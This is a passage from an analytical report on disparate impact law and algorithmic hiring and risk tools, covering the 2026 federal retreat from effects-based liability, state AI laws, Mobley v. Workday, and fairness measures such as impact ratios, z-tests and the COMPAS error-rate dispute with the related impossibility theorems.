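Congress wrote liability for effects into Title VII through the Civil Rights Act of 1991. The amended text refers to a practice that "causes a disparate impact" and does not mention intent. In *Wards Cove Packing v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court had required workers to prove that a practice lacked a business justification. The Act instead requires employers to prove that the practice is justified. Congress also said it was codifying business necessity as *Griggs* and the other decisions before *Wards Cove* had defined it, which is hard to reconcile with letting employers justify a practice merely because it is convenient.

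The Office relies on the principle that when a statute has two possible readings, lawyers should choose the one that avoids a constitutional problem. It adds that legal texts often use "necessary" loosely, to mean useful. The principle is respectable, but it applies only if the reading that avoids the problem is a fair one, and the Office's reading stretches the statute's wording considerably.

Former EEOC leaders, including former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a rebuttal on 1 July. According to *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), a summary by the law firm Husch Blackwell, they point out that even the 1964 text banned practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, which refers to effects. They consider *Callais* a poor guide because it concerned deliberate, race-based drawing of electoral districts. They also criticise the Office for relying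 on Justice Scalia's opinion in *Ricci*, which no other justice joined.

The majority in *Ricci* did not decide the constitutional question. It held that an employer may take race-conscious action to avoid disparate impact liability only if it has strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable. New Haven had no such evidence, so the white firefighters won. The former officials take this to show that Title VII's two bans can work together. The Office concludes instead that fear of a lawsuit led the city to discriminate even though it would not have been liable.

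*Ricci* partly supports both sides. It shows that the pressure exists, but one city's decision cannot show how common it is. The former officials object that the Office offers no evidence on this point, and the Office does rely on court cases and legal commentary rather than studies of employers. An employer worried about a disparity might instead check whether its test predicts job performance, which is the response *Griggs* was meant to encourage. Neither side has measured which response is more common.

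The former officials also call disparate impact one of the few legal guardrails that make employers examine automated decisions. This seems right, because if the law required intent, hardly any of the mechanisms in the previous section except masking would violate it. Nobody at Amazon, for example, decided to mark down the word "women's". The Office's test could still catch a model with no plausible link to the job, but most models are built to predict something an employer plausibly cares about.

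The *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, issued in September 2026 by the attorneys general of Massachusetts and 13 other states, maintains that liability for unjustified effects is constitutional and long established, and that neither the President nor a federal agency can rewrite a law that Congress passed. It also argues, on practical grounds, that looking at effects exposes disguised intentional discrimination and unconscious prejudice that would otherwise stay hidden. The Office would agree about disguised discrimination, but unconscious prejudice is harder to fit into its theory.

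The former officials have the better argument on the text and existing precedents. But the Supreme Court expressly left the constitutional question open in *Ricci*, and *Callais* shows the present Court is willing to narrow a statute Congress wrote in terms of results. The Office may therefore be right about how the Court will rule, even if it misreads the 1991 Act.

### What agencies enforce and what people can still sue over

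In April 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14281 directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing laws to the extent that they impose disparate impact liability. In September 2025, the EEOC told its staff to close pending complaints based only on that theory. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion, which guides the executive branch but does not bind the courts, then supplied a legal rationale. According to CBS News' *DOJ finds EEOC violated civil rights laws with guidelines that pressured employers*, the opinion is likely to cause difficulty mainly for workers who take their complaints to the EEOC.

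The position in December 2026 differs from one statute to the next.

| Federal law | What it covers | Will agencies act on unequal effects alone? | Can private plaintiffs sue over them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII | Race, colour, religion, sex and national origin in employment | No | Yes, under the 1991 text |
| Age Discrimination in Employment Act | Workers aged 40 and over | Low priority; the June opinion does not address age | Employees can; courts disagree about applicants |
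| Americans with Disabilities Act | Disability, including in employment | Low priority | Yes, over criteria that screen out disabled people |
| Fair Housing Act | Housing and home loans | Low priority | Yes |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Credit of all kinds | No, since 21 July 2026 | Doubtful |
| Title VI | Race, colour and national origin in federally funded programmes | Not under the Justice Department's rules, since December 2025 | No, since a 2001 Supreme Court decision |

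Federal policy matters most under Title VI, because only the government could enforce its rules on discriminatory effects. In December 2025, the Justice Department issued a final rule removing them from its own regulations. Patients passed over because of the hospital's cost model would have to allege intent to sue under Title VI, and they can no longer count on the Justice Department to act for them.

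The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau made a similar change for credit. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains that the Bureau removed the "effects test" and stated in its rule that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorise disparate impact claims. A lender still breaks the law if it designs or uses a neutral criterion as a proxy in order to disadvantage a group. Courts do not have to accept the Bureau's reading of the statute. But the Act protects lenders who follow the Bureau's rules in good faith, so even a borrower who persuades a court that the Bureau is wrong might lose.

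Housing law is harder for an agency to change because the Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities* (2015) that the Fair Housing Act covers unjustified unequal effects, though it required safeguards, including a "robust" showing that the policy caused the disparity. In lending, this means that if a credit score works badly for people with little credit history, a rejected mortgage applicant has a federal claim over its effects, but someone rejected for a car loan on the same score probably does not.

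In employment, the EEOC has been withdrawing its guidance piece by piece. In June it rescinded its guidance on voluntary affirmative action. In October it rescinded its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records, as Colvin (2026) reported in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*. It also sent a final rule withdrawing the Uniform Guidelines for White House review in October, but as of early December it does not appear to have published the rule. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has already removed references to the Guidelines from its hiring regulations.

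Losing the Guidelines could leave employers worse off in court. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) points out that the claim and the defence would both survive because they are in the statute. But employers would lose an officially approved way to prove the defence. The Guidelines were never binding law, since the EEOC acknowledges that it can make binding rules under Title VII only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting. Judges who found the Guidelines' validation methods persuasive can keep using them, but nobody yet knows whether they will.

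### States that look at effects and states that look for intent

A company that operates nationally must also follow state law, which the federal retreat does not change. California's employment law covers unjustified discriminatory effects, and its regulations have expressly applied this to automated decision systems since October 2025. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, even unintentionally. Colorado instead imposes duties on those who build and use such systems.

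The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, forbids developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Under the act, a disparate impact is not enough by itself to prove that intent, and only the state attorney general can enforce it. The act did not repeal the state's older employment law, which has its own disparate impact provision modelled on Title VII. A rejected job applicant may therefore have a disparate impact claim under the employment law, even without one under the AI statute.

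### Proportionality in Europe and Britain

An organisation can justify indirect discrimination under European directives or Britain's Equality Act 2010 only if it passes a proportionality test. Its aim must reflect a real need and not itself be discriminatory. The rule that causes the unequal outcome must help achieve that aim and go no further than reasonably necessary. British courts also weigh the importance of the aim against the harm to the disadvantaged group.

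The employer that rejects applicants with gaps in their work history has the legitimate aim of hiring people who will do well. Its rule helps a little, since people with gaps did somewhat worse on average. But the employer could ask applicants why they had a gap, which would distinguish parents who took time out from people who lost a job for poor work. Asking would cost very little, so the rule would probably fail. Under the Office of Legal Counsel's approach, even a small extra cost could be enough for the rule to pass.

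A British claimant does not have to explain why a rule has unequal effects. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), civil servants had to pass a test to become eligible for promotion. The pass rate of ethnic minority candidates was 40.3% of the white rate, and the rate for candidates aged 35 or over was 37.4% of the rate for younger ones. Nobody knew why the rates differed. The Supreme Court held that the claimants could rely on the disparity without explaining it, though the employer could still try to justify the test. This helps anyone challenging a model with thousands of inputs. The pass rates came from a report by occupational psychologists, so the case is also an example of an audit providing evidence for claimants against an employer.

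The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed opaque pay systems in *Danfoss* (1989). Women at a Danish company earned 6.85% less than men on average, and employees could not tell how the company calculated individual pay supplements. The court held that where a pay system is completely opaque and women in a reasonably large workforce earn less on average, the employer must prove that it does not discriminate.

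### Mobley v. Workday

The most important American test of these ideas is a lawsuit against Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle job applications. Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) calls it the first proposed class action to broadly target the algorithms in such software. Derek Mobley sued in 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and that every employer turned him down.

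The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) describes two Workday tools. Candidate Skills Match compares the skills in a job posting with those in an application and reports the match to the employer as strong, good, fair or low. The plaintiffs allege that the other, Workday Assessment Connector, detects when an employer disfavours candidates from a protected group and then recommends fewer of them. If so, it would be learning prejudice from past decisions. Workday replies that the Connector only links employers to other companies' AI features, and that customers can switch off or ignore Workday's own AI features.

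Workday was not the applicants' prospective employer, so the plaintiffs needed a theory that made a vendor liable. Judge Rita Lin accepted one in 2024. Anti-discrimination law covers an employer's agents, and she found that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that employers delegated a traditional hiring function, rejecting applicants, to Workday's software. In her view, the software took part in the decision rather than applying employers' criteria "in a rote way". She dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination, so the case then depended on the software's effects. The EEOC backed Mobley at that stage, as Bloomberg Government noted in *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025), but it is unlikely to do so today.

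In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to go ahead as a collective action, which people in a similar position can choose to join. It covers people aged 40 and over who applied through Workday's platform from 24 September 2020 onwards and were denied a recommendation. Workday objected that it doesn't make recommendations, that employers use its tools differently, and that applicants vary too much to share a case. Lin answered that the applicants share the question of whether the system disadvantages older people. She applied a low standard, close to plausibility, and the only immediate effect was that potential members would be notified of the case. Workday can ask her to break up the collective once both sides have gathered their evidence.

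Workday then argued that the federal age law lets employees, but not job applicants, sue over unequal effects. Lin rejected this argument, and according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she refused in July 2026 to let the company appeal the ruling immediately. The issue remains a serious risk for the plaintiffs because two other federal appeals courts have read the law as Workday does.

On 22 June 2026 Lin also allowed claims under California law, even for applicants who live elsewhere and applied for jobs in other states. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, explain that the link to California was the allegation that Workday designs, develops and operates its tools from its headquarters there. If this holds up on appeal, a vendor based in California could face that state's law on unequal effects for much of its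 business, whatever the federal government does. Lin also revived a disability claim by a plaintiff with asthma and a history of cancer. According to HR Dive, the plaintiff had added an explanation of how the screening could use medical leave and patterns of treatment and recovery as proxies for disability. Lin struck out a new race-based theory because it went beyond the amendments she had permitted.

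A class action would cover more people than the collective, because it normally includes everyone who fits the definition unless they opt out. The plaintiffs' request for one was due in January 2026, but a week before the deadline they asked for six more months. In the *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026), Lin wrote that the evidence strongly suggested their lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel". The lawyers had not subpoenaed any of Workday's customers, although they had received the customer list three months earlier. She cancelled the deadline anyway, and the two sides were still arguing over class treatment in November. Workday's objections from 2025 will matter more at this stage, because plausible allegations are no longer enough. If one employer rejects everyone with a "low" match and another never looks at the results, the plaintiffs will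 have to show that a single tool harmed both employers' applicants in the same way. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

### When an audit becomes evidence

To prove their case, the plaintiffs need to know how Workday's tools rate different groups. They asked for the results of Workday's bias tests of Candidate Skills Match, but Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler denied the request on 29 May 2026. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that attorney-client privilege protected the test data because Workday's lawyers had curated it and used the results in their legal work. Workday had shared the material only with people who needed it for that work. The plaintiffs also could not get applicants' records from Workday. CDF Labor Law (2026) explains that under Workday's contracts those records belong to its customers,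 so the plaintiffs have to seek them from those employers.

A company has good reason to arrange its testing this way. Suppose it audits a screening tool and finds an impact ratio of 0.7 for women, a gap too large to be due to chance. A woman who obtains the audit has most of what she needs for the first step of a disparate impact claim. If the audit also found that another version of the tool predicted performance just as well with a ratio of 0.9, and the company kept the original, that helps her with the third step, showing a less discriminatory alternative. Changing the tool because of the audit also carries a legal risk, since a rejected man might call the change disparate treatment.

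An employer gains no real protection by not testing, because it can be liable for effects it doesn't know about, and a plaintiff's expert can calculate the same ratio from its records. The safest course is therefore to test in private, through its lawyers. National Law Review recommends this to employers and expects privileged self-analysis to become more valuable as the official guidance disappears.

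Testing through lawyers may be good for applicants if companies fix what they find, but it distorts what everyone else sees. A vendor that tests ten tools this way and publishes separate audits of the six that did well will appear to have no problems. The law limits this a little, because a company generally has to disclose privileged tests if it relies on them in its defence, but that rule doesn't affect a company that keeps quiet about its tests.

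Some states have tried to encourage testing. California's regulations make an employer's anti-bias testing, or lack of it, relevant to a discrimination claim, along with the quality of the testing and what the employer did about the results, so employers there have a reason to test and to be able to show the tests to a court. Texas offers a defence to companies that discover a violation of its AI law through their own testing, but that law punishes only intentional discrimination, which a table of selection rates is unlikely to reveal.

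## What do bias tests measure, and why do the measures disagree?

The simplest bias tests compare groups' selection rates, which a company can calculate once it has used a tool on enough people. Other tests compare how often the tool is wrong about each group, or check whether a given score means the same thing in every group. A tool can do well on one measure and badly on another. When groups differ in their base rates (the share of each group that has the outcome the tool predicts), some of the measures are bound to conflict.

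### How large is the gap, and could chance explain it?

In the earlier example, the screening tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The impact ratio of 0.8 measures the gap among these applicants but does not show whether it would persist with the next two hundred. Even if the tool favoured neither sex, chance differences in who applied would usually produce slightly different rates, just as two runs of a hundred coin tosses rarely give the same number of heads.

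The usual check is the two-proportion z-test, which divides the gap by the typical size of the gaps that chance alone would produce:

z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[ s(1 − s) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and s is the selection rate for the two groups combined. In the example s is 0.45, so the typical chance gap is √(0.45 × 0.55 × 0.02) = 0.07, or 7 percentage points. The actual gap is 10 points, so z is about 1.4. By convention a gap is statistically significant if z is at least 1.96, because two groups with the same underlying rate would show a gap that large only about one time in twenty. The gap in the example is therefore not statistically significant.

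| Men selected | Women selected | Applicants in each group | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 100 | 0.80 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 40% | 1,000 | 0.80 | 4.5 |
| 50% | 46% | 10,000 | 0.92 | 5.7 |

With 1,000 applicants in each group, the same rates are very hard to attribute to chance. With 10,000, a gap of only 4 points has an even higher z, although its impact ratio comfortably passes the four-fifths rule. A high z is strong evidence that a gap exists, but the gap may be small. Lawyers and statisticians use the term practical significance for whether a gap is large enough to matter. In the last row, 400 more women would have advanced at the men's rate, and no formula can determine whether that difference is large enough to matter.

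The test can miss a serious disparity at a small employer, so people are mistaken when they read a low z as evidence that a tool is fair. With 100 applicants in each group, the number of women advancing would have to fall to 36, an impact ratio of 0.72, before the difference became statistically significant.

When many tests are run, about one in twenty will come out significant by chance even if there is nothing to find. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, which studied pymetrics, the vendor that scores applicants on how they play online games. They tested each job separately and counted adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and z was at least 1.96. By that standard, 17.6% of 772 jobs showed adverse impact against Black applicants, and 6.1% of 748 jobs showed it against Hispanic applicants. They then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg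 correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results. The figures fell to 10.6% for Black applicants and 0.8% for Hispanic applicants, so most of the findings of adverse impact against Black applicants held up, but few of those for Hispanic applicants did.

Some tools only score applicants and leave the threshold to the employer, so they have no selection rate. For these tools, New York City's audit law uses the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants, as Gerchick and colleagues explain. This can understate the disparity if the employer interviews only the top few. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, their scores follow bell curves of the same width, and the women's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower. About 46% of women and 54% of men score above the median, a ratio of 0.85. Among the top 5% of applicants,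 the ratio of women to men is about 0.66.

### Counting right and wrong predictions

Selection rates don't depend on whether the tool's predictions were correct. Checking the predictions requires a record of what happened to people afterwards, including those the tool rated poorly, and employers rarely have one for the applicants they rejected. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) reports that many legal and professional frameworks compare selection rates, which, unlike error rates, can be calculated without a reliable record of outcomes.

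Criminal courts have better records, and the best-known argument about error rates concerns COMPAS, a tool that courts use. COMPAS, sold by the company Northpointe, scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of all 18,610 people the county assessed in 2013 and 2014, and matched the pretrial cases to court and jail records.

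ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counted someone as reoffending if they had a new arrest within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and some minor violations. It treated any score of 5 or more as a prediction that the person would reoffend, because Northpointe labelled scores of 1 to 4 "low". These choices gave the following counts for Black and white defendants.

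| | Black, low score | Black, higher score | White, low score | White, higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new arrest | 990 | 805 | 1,139 | 349 |
| New arrest | 532 | 1,369 | 461 | 505 |

Each common error measure is one of these numbers divided by a total. The measures differ in which people the total includes.

| Measure | Question | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
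| Base rate | What share of the group had a new arrest? | 1,901 ÷ 3,696 = 51% | 966 ÷ 2,454 = 39% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | Of people with no new arrest, what share had a higher score? | 805 ÷ 1,795 = 45% | 349 ÷ 1,488 = 23% |
| True positive rate (TPR) | Of people with a new arrest, what share had a higher score? | 1,369 ÷ 1,901 = 72% | 505 ÷ 966 = 52% |
| Precision, or positive predictive value (PPV) | Of people with a higher score, what share had a new arrest? | 1,369 ÷ 2,174 = 63% | 505 ÷ 854 = 59% |
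| Accuracy | What share of all predictions were right? | 2,359 ÷ 3,696 = 64% | 1,644 ÷ 2,454 = 67% |

The false negative rate is one minus the true positive rate, or 28% for Black defendants and 48% for white defendants. Selection rates can be calculated from the same counts. If a low score is the favourable outcome, 41% of Black defendants and 65% of white defendants received it, an impact ratio of 0.63.

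Checking calibration requires a longer table, with a column for each score from 1 to 10, to see whether people with the same score, such as 7, have new arrests equally often in each group. Precision combines everyone above the threshold, so a calibrated score can still have unequal precision if a larger share of those people have a 9 or 10 in one group than in another. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) found that COMPAS was approximately calibrated for Black and white defendants.

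COMPAS was not calibrated across men and women. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) shows that fewer than half of the women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. Women with a 7 reoffended at about the same rate as men with a 5. Northpointe offered a version for women, but Broward County didn't use it. A claim that a score is calibrated is therefore incomplete unless it names the groups compared.

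### The COMPAS dispute

In May 2016, ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, based mainly on its false positive rates. Among people who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher score. Among those who were arrested again, white defendants were much more likely to have had a low score. Counting only scores of 8 or more as predictions of reoffending lowered the false positive rates to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, but increased the ratio between them.

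Criminal records explain part of this gap. Chouldechova looked at people with no new arrest and found that the odds of a higher score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. After she adjusted for age, sex, the number of earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.7 times as high.

Northpointe replied that the tool was racially neutral because its higher scores were correct about equally often for both races. Among people who received a higher score, 63% of Black people and 59% of white people were later arrested again. Statisticians call this kind of equality predictive parity. Northpointe said it had designed the tool to achieve it, and ProPublica's own figures supported the claim of parity.

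Both sides were describing the same eight numbers. A defendant who won't reoffend cares about the false positive rate, which is the risk that someone like them gets a higher score. A judge looking at a higher score cares about precision, because the judge doesn't yet know who will reoffend.

The share of low-scoring defendants who are arrested again is easy to confuse with the share of rearrested defendants who had low scores. ProPublica found that white defendants with a new arrest were more likely than Black defendants with a new arrest to have had a low score. Its follow-up article, *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*, instead stated that white defendants with low scores were far more likely to face new charges than Black defendants with similar scores. ProPublica's table shows the reverse, with new arrests for 29% of low-scoring white defendants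 and 35% of low-scoring Black defendants.

The data also contained a mistake. ProPublica required two full years of records for people with no new arrest, but kept some people with a new arrest after following them for less time. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) calculates that this raised the overall rate of new arrests from 36.2% to 45.1%. The precision figures are therefore too high, but the correction has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

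### Why the measures cannot all be equal

Chouldechova showed that the disagreement follows from arithmetic. Suppose a share p of a group will reoffend, and a tool flags some people as high risk. Out of N people:

1. The number flagged correctly is TPR × p × N.
2. Precision is the correct flags divided by all the flags. So for every correct flag there are (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV wrong ones, and the number of wrong flags is TPR × p × N × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV.
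3. The false positive rate is the number of wrong flags divided by the (1 − p) × N people who will not reoffend.

N cancels, which leaves

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If two groups have the same precision and the same true positive rate, only the first term can differ between them, and it depends on the base rate. Take two groups of 1,000 people and a tool whose precision and true positive rate are both 0.7 in each group. In the group with a base rate of 0.5, the tool finds 350 of the 500 people who will reoffend and wrongly flags 150 of the other 500, a false positive rate of 0.30. In the group with a base rate of 0.3, it finds 210 of 300 and wrongly flags 90 of the other 700, a rate of 0.13. Nobody designed the tool to be harsher on the first group. Its false positive rate is higher because it has more wrong flags among fewer people who will not reoffend.

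The formula guarantees some, but not all, of the imbalance ProPublica found in the COMPAS error rates. With the base rates in the table, equal precision and equal true positive rates would make the false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, mainly because the tool had a higher true positive rate for Black defendants.

An agency that wants equal false positive rates must give up something else. Chouldechova calculated that if COMPAS kept precision at 59% for both races and lowered the false positive rate for Black defendants to the white rate, it would miss about 70% of the Black defendants who had a new arrest. She generally preferred to let precision differ. According to ProPublica, when she rearranged the scores so that they were wrong about equally often for both races, precision rose from 63% to 69% for Black defendants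 and stayed at 59% for white defendants. A higher score would then have been stronger evidence against a Black defendant than against a white one.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about scores, which does not depend on any threshold. They considered three conditions:

- The score is calibrated within each group.
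- People who will have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
- People who will not have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

They proved that a score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly. A short version of the argument uses averages. Write x₁ for the average score of people who will have the outcome and x₀ for the average score of those who won't. The group's overall average is then p × x₁ + (1 − p) × x₀. Calibration makes this average equal to p, because the scores are true probabilities. Rearranging gives

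p/(1 − p) = x₀/(1 − x₁)

If x₀ and x₁ are the same in both groups, the right-hand side is also the same, so the base rates must be equal. The only exception is perfect prediction, where x₀ is 0 and x₁ is 1, which makes the division meaningless. Kleinberg and his colleagues also proved that if a score nearly meets all three conditions, either its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The theorem applies to any method of assigning risk scores, including a panel of human judges.

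Equal selection rates also conflict with equal error rates when base rates differ. A group's selection rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is its base rate. Suppose a hiring tool has a true positive rate of 0.7 and a false positive rate of 0.2 for both men and women, but 50% of the men who apply would do the job well and only 30% of the women would. The tool selects 45% of the men and 35% of the women, so its impact ratio is 0.78 and it fails the four-fifths rule despite having identical error rates. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) gives the general result. When base rates differ, a useful but imperfect score can satisfy at most one of three conditions: equal selection rates at every threshold, equal error rates at every threshold, and calibration. The paper also notes that researchers on educational and employment tests found similar conflicts in the 1960s and 1970s.

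### Can a tool come close enough?

The theorems concern exact equality, but few people would object to false positive rates of 20% and 21%. In *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023), Bell, Bynum and colleagues allowed the false positive rate, the false negative rate and precision each to differ between groups by up to 5 percentage points. Many combinations of the three measures then became possible when the groups' base rates were less than 20 points apart, and more accurate tools had more possible combinations.

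They then looked for such combinations in five real datasets. For predictions of employment in New York, where the base rates for men and women were 4 points apart, they could meet all three tolerances whatever share of people the tool selected. For results on a German exam in Ukraine, where the base rates for rural and urban students were 18 points apart, they could not meet all three at any share. On a Ukrainian-language exam, a gap of 6 points between the sexes was also too large, because the base rates were about 4% and 11% and Chouldechova's formula depends on the ratio p/(1 − p), which is nearly three times as high at 11% as at 4%.

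In their experiments, Bell and colleagues used everyone's actual outcomes to search for a set of people that met the tolerances. A real tool has to choose people before anyone knows their outcomes, so it may not be able to find that set. Tolerances also help less when a tool is mediocre. In the example with base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, if precision and true positive rates average 0.7 and each can differ by 5 points between the groups, the false positive rates are still about 11 points apart.

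*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2020) describes another way to reduce the conflict. The theorems apply when the same output has to be both calibrated and equal in its errors. The paper instead requires calibration only of the score, and equal error rates only of the yes-or-no decisions based on it. Chouldechova's adjustment of COMPAS shows roughly how this can work. After the adjustment, about 69% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants had a new arrest, compared with about 41% of unflagged Black defendants and 29% of unflagged white defendants. Suppose the tool reports just these four percentages as scores. Each score is correct on average for the people who get it, and a judge who detains everyone above 50% will make errors at about the same rates for both races.

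This makes the scores less informative. Some Black defendants whose individual risk is above 50% now share a score of 41% with people at much lower risk, so the judge can no longer tell them apart by score. Reich and Vijaykumar acknowledge that equal error rates require departing from the most accurate decisions, and that precision will still differ between groups.

Better predictions help more reliably. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, derived an equation for any score that is calibrated over the population as a whole:

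miscalibration between groups + imbalance in scores = mean squared error × difference in group share

Mean squared error is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, which is counted as 1 or 0. The difference in group share is the group's share of the people who have the outcome minus its share of those who don't. In the COMPAS data, Black defendants were 66% of the Black and white people with a new arrest and 55% of those without one, a difference of about 12 points. The two terms on the left are weighted totals. Removing one without making the score more accurate increases the other by the same amount, whereas halving the mean squared error halves their sum. In experiments on standard datasets, Elzayn and Goldin found that many methods for making models fairer mostly exchanged one kind of unfairness for another.

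A low total is also not enough to show that a score treats each group well, because unfairness in one direction can cancel unfairness in the other.

### Are unequal error rates evidence of unfairness?

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue against using error rates to test fairness. In their view, a fair decision-maker estimates each person's risk as well as possible and applies the same threshold to everyone. Even then, error rates will usually differ between groups.

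Suppose everyone's risk of reoffending is either 60% or 20%, a court knows each person's risk exactly, and it detains everyone above 50%. Group A has 100 people at each level. Group B has 50 people at 60% and 150 at 20%.

| | Detained | Detained who would not have reoffended | All who would not have reoffended | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 100 | 40 | 120 | 33% |
| Group B | 50 | 20 | 140 | 14% |

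The court has treated people with the same risk the same way, but group A's false positive rate is more than twice group B's. To equalise the rates by changing only its treatment of group A, the court would have to release about 57 of group A's 100 high-risk people while still detaining everyone in group B with the same risk. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Whether a court applies the same standard depends on how it treats people close to the threshold, while error rates average over everyone on either side of it.

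Corbett-Davies and Goel estimated what equal rates would require in Broward County, where 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants had a new arrest for a violent offence. They assumed that the right policy was to detain anyone with at least a 25% risk of violent reoffending, which means accepting four detentions to prevent one violent crime. Equalising the false positive rates would then take thresholds of 17% for one race and 31% for the other. (The paper assigns the 31% threshold to white defendants. This must be a slip, since it would widen the gap, and the paper goes on to describe the threshold for white defendants as too strict.)

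Corbett-Davies and Goel also show that a false positive rate can fall even when decisions have not improved. If police began arresting many more Black people for minor drug offences and the courts released them as low risk, the false positive rate for Black defendants would fall, because the same number of people would be wrongly detained out of a larger number who would not have reoffended violently. A developer could also lower the rate by making the predictions worse. When they blurred the risk estimates for Black defendants, the false positive rates for the two races became equal only once those estimates were barely better than guessing.

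This is a good argument against treating a gap in error rates as proof of discrimination, but a weaker argument that the gap doesn't matter. Suppose a court added 12 months to the sentence of every flagged defendant. By Chouldechova's calculation, the average extra sentence for people who do not reoffend would be 12 months multiplied by their false positive rate. With the COMPAS rates, Black defendants who do not reoffend would serve about 2.6 months more on average than white defendants who do not reoffend. Nathan Srebro, a computer scientist who helped develop the equal error rate standard, told ProPublica that one group ends up "paying the price for the uncertainty" of the algorithm. This harm occurs even if the court applies one threshold to everyone, and it is a reason to ask whether the threshold is too low for a tool that is wrong so often.

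Calibration doesn't rule out discrimination. In the earlier lending example, calibrated scores led the lender to reject every applicant with a thin credit file. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that a bank could produce a result like this on purpose. If most Black applicants live in postcodes with high default rates, the bank could score people by postcode alone, ignoring income and credit history. The scores would be calibrated as long as Black and white residents of each postcode defaulted at the same rate. To catch this, an auditor would have to check whether the bank had left out information that separates safe borrowers from risky ones.

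### What if the recorded outcomes are biased?

The argument for a single threshold depends on accurate risk estimates, but COMPAS was tested against arrests. Chouldechova warns that arrests are only a partial record of offending, citing FBI figures that police had solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. As in the patrol example, uneven policing can make measured base rates differ between groups that behave the same way.

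Using arrests to measure reoffending could mislead an auditor. For example, two groups of 1,000 people might each include 400 who will reoffend. A tool flags 400 people in each group and is right about 280 of them, so it works equally well for both. Police arrest 75% of the reoffenders in the first group and 50% of those in the second. The auditor sees new arrests for 210 of the 400 flagged people in the first group and 140 of the 400 in the second, so precision appears to be 53% and 35%. The tool therefore seems too harsh on the second group. A developer who corrected this apparent bias would raise the scores of the first group, which police already watch more closely.

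Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that this problem has no easy solution. They suggest predicting arrests for violent offences instead of minor ones, since researchers believe police record violent crime more evenly. That probably helps with drug offences, where enforcement varies most, but nobody can fully check it without a record of offending that doesn't come from the police.

Selection rates avoid this difficulty because they don't use outcomes. But an employer can't tell from selection rates alone whether a disparity reflects a real difference in the applicants. Adjusting the data until the base rates match isn't a reliable remedy either. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites an experiment by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data to equalise the base rates. The usual measures then showed parity, but data from an audit study still showed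 a disparity of about 10%.

### What none of the measures cover

A lottery would pass most of these tests, even though it would be useless for finding good employees. If an employer picked half of its applicants at random, the impact ratio would be close to 1 and both error rates would be about 50% in every group. Comparing groups doesn't establish that a tool is valid, meaning that it predicts what its user says it predicts. Bommasani and colleagues say they did not measure whether performance in pymetrics's games predicts performance at work, although they had data on more than 4 million applications.

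People with higher COMPAS scores had new arrests about twice as often as people with low scores. But at ProPublica's threshold, the predictions were correct for only 65% of all defendants. With the corrected data, predicting that nobody would have a new arrest would have been correct for about 64%. The separate score for violent offences was much weaker. Of the people it flagged, 21% of Black defendants and 17% of white defendants had a new arrest for a violent offence. Those rates are fairly close to predictive parity, but about four in five flagged people of either race had no such arrest within two years.

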